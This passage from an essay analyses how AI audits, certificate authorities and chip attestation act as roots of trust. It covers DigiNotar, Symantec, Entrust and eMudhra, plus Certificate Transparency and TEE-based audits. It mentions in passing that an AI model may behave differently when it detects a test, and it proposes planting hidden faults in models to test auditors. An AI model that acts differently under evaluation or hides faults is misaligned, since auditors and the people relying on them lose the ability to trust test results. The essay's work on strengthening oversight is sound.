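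Accreditation can also rely on the wrong standards. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could ignore the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than it protects the public.

### What is harder about auditing AI

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more of them wanted to join than the experiment needed. In AI, by contrast, NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* describes a substantial gap between the demand for experts in responsible AI and the supply. If only six organisations can audit a frontier developer and four have ties to it, only two can enter the lottery. New auditors also need time to learn a developer's systems. If that takes six months, an auditor who changes clients every year spends half its time learning, while one who stays for four years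 spends an eighth. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning a new client's systems takes a lot of time, but longer assignments also give auditor and client more time to become friends.

Secrecy makes second audits of AI models harder. A college in Gujarat could sample a factory's outlet pipe, but a second AI auditor needs access to a model that its developer guards closely, and every additional auditor increases the risk of a leak. Running the auditor's tests inside attested hardware, as Schnabl and colleagues propose, would let a second auditor test the same model without receiving a copy. But a surprise audit is difficult to arrange if the developer has to grant access first.

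The most serious problem is that a repeat test may not reveal the truth, because a second auditor can honestly repeat the first one's mistake. In Gujarat, auditors and colleges measured the same pollutants in the same places with the same methods, but an AI model may behave differently when it detects a test, as Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) also argue in *The Law of Evaluation* that short-term tests reveal little about how a system performs in real use.

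An accuracy bonus based on second audits could penalize the better auditor. Suppose a model hides a dangerous fault in 80 percent of audits. If one auditor finds the fault, a second audit would miss it four times out of five, and the first auditor would lose the bonus despite being right.

Biopsies and follow-up scans later provide better evidence about the hospital's model by showing which tumours it missed. The regulator could hold back part of the auditor's fee for two years and pay it only if the audit's error rates roughly match the hospital's records. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certification in general to be based on real-world outcomes like these.

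An idea that Duflo and colleagues take from the economist David Rahman might offer a way to test frontier auditors' work without waiting for a catastrophe. The person who hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A clearinghouse could ask developers to train models with hidden faults and mix them in with the ordinary audits. An auditor who found only two of ten planted faults would deserve less trust than one who found nine, even if nobody knew what faults the other models had. The developer would have to keep the secret from its own auditor, and the test would cover only the kinds of fault that somebody had thought to plant.

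## Can a dishonest trust root be detected and replaced?

The closest precedent for removing a bad trust root comes from the web. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate stating that the site's key belongs to the bank's web address. An issuer, called a certificate authority, signs this certificate, often for a fee from the site's owner. Like the doctor, the visitor relies on a signature that someone else arranged. Browsers accept certificates from dozens of issuers, and almost any of them can vouch for any website, so one bad issuer puts every site at risk.

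### Issuers that lost the browsers' trust

In the summer of 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer, and created more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's sites. Someone used the Google certificate to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran. DigiNotar noticed the break-in in July but didn't tell the browser makers. The fraud came out in late August, when Chrome, which had a built-in list of the genuine issuers for Google's sites, warned an Iranian user about the false certificate. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted issuers within days, and it was bankrupt by the end of September.

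Symantec was far larger, with about 30 percent of the web's valid certificates in 2015. That year Google discovered that Symantec staff had issued a certificate for google.com without permission during a test. In 2017 a researcher found more unauthorised certificates, and Google concluded that Symantec had failed to supervise partners who had issued at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec replied that only 127 were faulty and that they had harmed no consumers. Chrome phased out Symantec's old certificates between April and October 2018. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to DigiCert for about $950 million and a stake in the buyer, so losing the browsers' trust did not ruin the company.

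Google, Apple and Mozilla stopped trusting new Entrust certificates in November 2024, although there was no known attack. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Entrust's chief executive told customers that the events had "no security implications", according to Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*. Entrust sold its public certificate business to a rival, Sectigo, in 2025.

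The quickest response came after a researcher reported on 17 October 2026 that anyone could work out eight private keys belonging to eMudhra, an Indian certificate issuer. Such a key should be a random number more than 100 digits long. *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds* (Helme, 2026) describes recovering all eight in under a second, because each was below 256 and one was 4. An attacker could have used them to impersonate any website.

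Chrome and Firefox blocked eMudhra's compromised keys the same day, Apple on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October (*eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise*, 2026). eMudhra blamed a mistake during key generation. Its shares fell 40 percent in two days, and on 22 October it announced that it would stop issuing website certificates (Otto, *eMudhra kills its certificate business after researchers cracked its private keys*, 2026).

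### What auditors missed and public logs showed

Browser makers require issuers to pass regular audits, but each issuer chooses and pays its own auditor. DigiNotar had passed its audits, but the security firm Fox-IT later found out-of-date software, no antivirus protection on the servers it examined, and a single weak password that opened all the certificate servers. After the October discovery, eMudhra also chose its own independent reviewer, KPMG.

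Even an honest auditor usually sees only a sample. If an issuer has signed a million certificates, 100 of them false, an auditor who checks 1,000 at random has less than a 10 percent chance of finding any of the false ones.

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs that lets anyone check which certificates have been issued. Engineers at Google developed it after the DigiNotar affair. The issuer submits each new certificate to several logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp. Chrome rejects certificates that lack these timestamps. Each log also publishes a hash that covers all its entries, so nobody can delete or change an old entry unnoticed. A bank can search the logs for its own domain name and find any certificate it never ordered. Google found Symantec's unauthorized certificate for google.com this way.

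The logs expose a false certificate only after someone has signed it, and they protect only people whose software rejects unlogged certificates. Helme points out that many common programs, including curl, Python and Git, check neither the logs nor whether an issuer has revoked a certificate. No certificate signed with eMudhra's weak keys appeared in the logs, so users of the main browsers were safe. Nobody knows whether attackers used the keys against other software.

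Detection also requires someone to look for problems. The eight certificates were public for about 18 months before anyone reported the problem, according to iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens*. They passed every formal check because a public key made from the number 4 is valid. A verifier that checks attestations could miss a weak chip key for the same reason.

### What browser makers want

Browser makers have better incentives than the auditors, because they don't depend on issuers for fees and they lose users if browsing becomes unsafe. They can also act without proving dishonesty. Google requires issuers to offer Chrome's users more value than risk. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from eMudhra's last root after 16 November, because the company hadn't convincingly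 shown that the danger was limited to the eight known keys. The issuer had to prove it was safe, a much tougher standard than chip vendors face.

But browser makers have interests of their own. Google runs an issuer, Google Trust Services, which could gain customers when browsers stop trusting a rival. Removing a big issuer also breaks websites, and users may blame the browser. Symantec's customers had more than a year to move, whereas eMudhra, which first estimated that about 30,000 certificates would need replacing, lost one of its roots within days. This is partly because eMudhra's case was more dangerous, since anyone could guess its keys, but an issuer with a third of the market is also much harder to remove.

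Google's latest rule does at least affect its own certificate issuer. From 15 March 2027, Chrome will warn visitors away from sites whose issuers use a type of key called P-256 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Chrome’s March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline*). Google Trust Services now discourages customers from using one of its own roots (Cyber Security News Report, 2026, *Chrome will distrust P-256 CA keys on March 15, 2027*). Google announced the rule on 3 December, leaving 102 days to comply. Intel's attestation certificates also use P-256 keys, but Chrome doesn't check them, and no company has comparable power over chip vendors.

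### Why chip vendors are harder to drop

A website can replace its certificate in minutes, often for free, but if the doctor's verifier stops accepting a vendor's chips, the hospital has to buy new servers or find a cloud company that uses another vendor's chips. A software update may not fix the old chips. Unmitigated Risk's *Confidential Computing’s Inconvenient Truth* (2026) describes how a researcher extracted a root key in March 2026 from Gemini Lake, an Intel chip for cheap computers. The secret depends on fuses in the silicon, which no update can change. Nobody has shown the same attack on current server chips.

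The cost of replacement makes the threat of removal less believable. Suppose 1,000 hospitals run the diagnostic model on servers that cost $200,000 each and last five years. If the servers are on average halfway through their lives, scrapping them all today would waste $100 million. Suppose also that the vendor's false attestations cause $20 million of harm a year. If the hospitals instead replace each server when it wears out, the harm falls steadily to zero over five years and totals $50 million. The hospitals would therefore do better to keep the old servers until they wear out, and the vendor can predict this.

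Staged revocation fits this situation better. Verifiers would keep accepting existing chips but refuse any made after a certain date. Hospitals wouldn't have to scrap anything, and the vendor would immediately lose $40 million a year in sales to them. Google did this with Entrust, continuing to accept certificates logged before the cut-off. It used the log's timestamp because an issuer can backdate a certificate.

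Chips would need a similar log, in which each vendor publishes a certificate for every chip when the chip leaves the factory. Otherwise a vendor could backdate new chips. Staged revocation also works better against carelessness than against fraud, since a vendor that had forged attestations could keep forging them for old chips. This is why browser makers kept trusting Entrust's existing certificates but blocked eMudhra's weak keys immediately.

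Removing a vendor immediately would be less disruptive if operators had spare suppliers. An operator that runs half its work on another vendor's machines would lose half its capacity instead of all of it. This is realistic for a diagnostic model that runs on ordinary servers, but much less so for the largest AI models, which need GPUs that few companies make.

A contract could require a vendor to refund chips that independent verifiers stop accepting. The vendor would then bear the $100 million cost in the example instead of the hospitals. Threatening to reject the chips would worry the vendor more, and carrying out the threat would cost the hospitals less. The contract would have to name who decides when a refund is due, because vendors have so far excluded the most damaging physical attacks from what their chips must resist.

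Some chip identities can be renewed. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* explains that a factory reset gives an Intel machine a new identity, so a cloud company's earlier statement that it holds the machine no longer matches that identity. A reset helps after a thief has copied a key from one machine, but it doesn't fix the flaw that let the thief in or protect against a dishonest vendor.

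A certifier is easier to replace than a chip vendor, because a verifier can delete one certifier's key and add another's. But somebody then has to retest the pipelines, and there may be few qualified replacements. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, a role similar to that of browser makers. It would have the same problem browser makers had with Symantec if one auditor had certified a large share of the pipelines in use.

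### Apple's log of approved software

A public log can also cover the software that attestation approves. The best-known example is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. According to Unmitigated Risk, Apple publishes every production build in a log, and a user's device communicates only with servers whose attested measurements match an entry. Apple also provides a virtual environment where researchers can run and examine the server software.

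To read one user's requests by sending them to a server with altered software, Apple would have to publish the altered version, where researchers might find it, or produce a false attestation. The log therefore deters dishonest operators, though it can't stop them.

Outsiders still have to trust Apple's hardware, because a researcher who runs the software on a Mac learns nothing about the machines in Apple's data centres. Apple says it photographs the components of each server at high resolution before sealing it, and that an unaffiliated observer monitors its later checks. The observer adds some protection, but users can't repeat the inspection. The log also doesn't show whether the AI model gives good answers.

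The measurement itself can be a weak point in this kind of service. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) discusses an audit in which the security firm Trail of Bits examined WhatsApp's private AI service and stressed gaps in what the measurement covers. Settings supplied when a program starts can change its behaviour without changing its hash. In the hospital, a setting that hides findings below a certain size could make version 3.2 miss small tumours while every measurement still matched the log.

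Apple's log works partly because Apple controls the whole system. An ordinary server combines parts from many suppliers, and each combination gives a different measurement. Unmitigated Risk's *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* gives an example in which three versions of the firmware, two of the bootloader, four of the kernel and three of the start-up files produce 72 valid measurements for one server model, or 360 for five models. Loading order can also change the measurement. Standards exist for publishing approved measurements, but most manufacturers don't publish theirs, and there is no public database of them.

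A hospital could avoid much of this by packaging its pipeline into a single sealed image, as Amazon's Nitro Enclaves require. One image has one measurement, so the regulator could log that measurement when it clears version 3.2. If the regulator later withdrew clearance, it could add a second entry to make the withdrawal visible to any verifier that checks the log.

### Requiring two roots

The chip chain and the certifier vouch for different things, so dishonesty in either one is enough to make a pass unreliable. Two roots that vouch for the same thing can protect the doctor if her computer requires them to agree. For example, the hospital could run each scan on an AMD machine and an Intel machine, and the doctor would accept the report only if both attested to version 3.2 and reached the same finding.

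Suppose each of two vendors has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt. If the risks are independent, the chance that both are corrupt is 1 percent. If half of each vendor's risk comes from a shared cause, such as a government order to both companies, that cause alone corrupts both 5 percent of the time, and separate failures raise the total to about 5.3 percent. Adding the second vendor then roughly halves the risk instead of cutting it to a tenth.

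The table applies this to the earlier example, in which a chip chain holds with probability 0.9, a certifier holds with probability 0.7, and the doctor needs a credibility χ of about 0.57.

| Who must vouch for the report | χ if all failures are independent | χ if half of each risk is shared within a pair |
|---|---|---|
| One chip vendor and one certifier | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Two chip vendors and one certifier | 0.69 | 0.66 |
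| One chip vendor and two certifiers | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Two chip vendors and two certifiers | 0.90 | 0.78 |

Adding a second certifier would help much more here than adding a second chip vendor, because the certifier is the weaker root. It may also be cheaper, since the hospital wouldn't need more hardware.

If the doctor insists on two vendors, the hospital can't replace either quickly. With three vendors, the doctor could accept agreement between any two. If the risks are independent, at least two of the three are corrupt 2.8 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for both vendors in a pair. But verifiers could drop a vendor overnight and the hospital would still have two left.

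Using more vendors also makes it harder to keep data secret, as both *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* and Schnabl and colleagues point out. Each machine has to read the patient's scan, so one corrupt vendor is enough to leak it. If two vendors each have an independent 10 percent chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one is corrupt is 19 percent.

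### When two signatures amount to one

An attested AI service often already carries two signatures, one from the maker of the main processor and one from NVIDIA for the GPU. The GPU's evidence reaches the doctor through the processor, so the two roots are less independent than they look. In one design Gloria Z describes, software on the processor fetches the GPU's attestation and adds the outcome to the report the processor signs.

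An attacker who can forge the processor's attestation can therefore pair it with a genuine GPU attestation from somewhere else, as TEE.fail demonstrated. If the processor has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt, the doctor faces at least a 10 percent risk, however honest NVIDIA is. The GPU's signature is useful evidence that a genuine NVIDIA chip exists, but it can't make up for a corrupt processor.

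eMudhra's weak keys show a similar failure on the web. Sectigo's root had also signed all eight of them, according to Helme. Its signature added no protection, because both companies were vouching for the same guessable keys. It made matters worse, since a program that trusted either company would accept a forgery.

Before counting two roots as independent, a receiver should ask what could corrupt both. AMD and Intel design their chips separately, but TEE.fail extracted keys from both companies' processors with the same equipment. Both companies are American, so the US government has power over both. Gloria Z thinks vendors from a single country would probably be unacceptable for checking compliance with an international treaty. A shared government matters much less for a hospital report, because few governments would corrupt a chip vendor to falsify a diagnosis.

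### Running the audit inside attested hardware

Attestation can also replace some of the trust a receiver places in an auditor. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, an audit runs inside a protected machine, so neither the auditor nor the developer can change the result.

The developer may first use a protected machine to make a compressed copy of its model, with an attestation linking the copy to the original. For the audit, the developer uploads the encrypted model and the auditor uploads the encrypted test. The machine verifiably runs the test on the model, then publishes the score in a public log together with hashes of the model and the test. Neither side sees the other's files. Later, when a user sends a question, a protected machine checks that it has loaded the model named in the log. It returns the answer with an attestation that links the question, the answer, the model and the score.

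In the hospital, the doctor could check that the model which read her scan is the one that got the published score. She could also keep the attestation and show it to the regulator if the report proved wrong.

The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which have no GPU. Schnabl and colleagues used a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, compressed to save memory, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests. They compared the enclave with an ordinary processor and with a GPU running the uncompressed model.

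| | Protected enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Score on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the ordinary processor with the GPU. The cost hardly matters for an audit, because a 10-million-token test would cost $580 on the enclave, far less than a human auditor. Time is a bigger problem, because the same test would take 63 days on one enclave and 14 hours on the GPU, though an auditor could divide it among many machines. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about five times.

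The gap in test scores is more worrying for the doctor. If the hospital runs the full model but the audit covered a compressed copy, the published score describes a different pipeline from the one she relies on. The attestation proves how the developer made the copy, but it can't prove that the copy behaves like the full model. Protected GPUs would solve this for small models, but the largest models don't fit on one GPU. *Frontier AI Auditing* judges that its two highest assurance levels, which include ruling out deception by the developer, aren't yet feasible.

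Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that everyone involved has to trust the hardware vendor, which is Amazon in their prototype. Attestation prevents an auditor from misreporting a score, but it makes it possible for the vendor to do so. This is worthwhile if the doctor already relies on the same vendor. Suppose two-thirds of the certifier's 30 percent risk comes from altered results and the rest from badly chosen tests. An attested audit removes the first part, so the certifier's credibility rises from 0.7 to 0.9. With a chip chain at 0.9, χ rises from 0.63 to 0.81. If the audit ran on another vendor's chip with its own 10 percent risk, χ would be only 0.73, because either vendor could then fake a pass.

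The auditor still chooses the test, and the machine will run it even if it leaves out older scanners. Keeping the test secret prevents the developer from training on it, but also prevents the doctor from seeing what it leaves out. A second auditor could inspect the test under a confidentiality agreement, so the doctor would need to trust at least one of the two auditors.

### Open designs and inspected chips

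If attestation moves more trust to chip vendors, checking the chips themselves becomes more important. Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem with using protected machines in AI governance. Several projects, including OpenTitan, Tropic Square and Caliptra, now publish designs for the part of a chip that holds keys and measures software. Some open designs have reached commercial products such as Chromebooks.

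Open designs would help researchers find mistakes sooner, because they wouldn't first have to reconstruct a secret design, as Shen and Qin did with AMD's. But these projects cover only a small part of a processor. TEE.fail exploited a weakness in main memory encryption, which an open key store wouldn't have fixed.

A published design also doesn't show what the factory built. Independent inspectors could buy chips at random, take them apart and compare them with the design. If a vendor had altered one chip in 100, inspecting 300 would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip. If it had altered only ten chips in a million, for one particular customer, the chance would be 0.3 percent. Inspection is therefore much better at catching a flaw in a whole product line than a targeted one.

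Gloria Z notes that letting an inspector into a vendor's factory only transfers the trust to the inspector. If the vendor chose and paid the inspectors, they would have the same reasons for leniency as other paid certifiers. Large buyers could instead hire them jointly, and several teams could inspect chips from the same batch. Repeating an inspection is easier than repeating an AI audit because the vendor doesn't have to grant access to a secret model.

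Even a perfect inspection can't show whether the vendor kept copies of the keys. Instead of using a factory-made key, a chip can derive one from tiny physical differences that arise in manufacturing, using a physically unclonable function. The vendor would then have no key to copy, but it could still certify a false key that belongs to no chip.

A public log of chip certificates would make it riskier for a vendor to certify a false key. If verifiers accepted only logged chips, the vendor would have to list the false key among the real ones. An inspector at the factory could compare the number of entries with the number of chips shipped, and the vendor would have to explain any extra entry.
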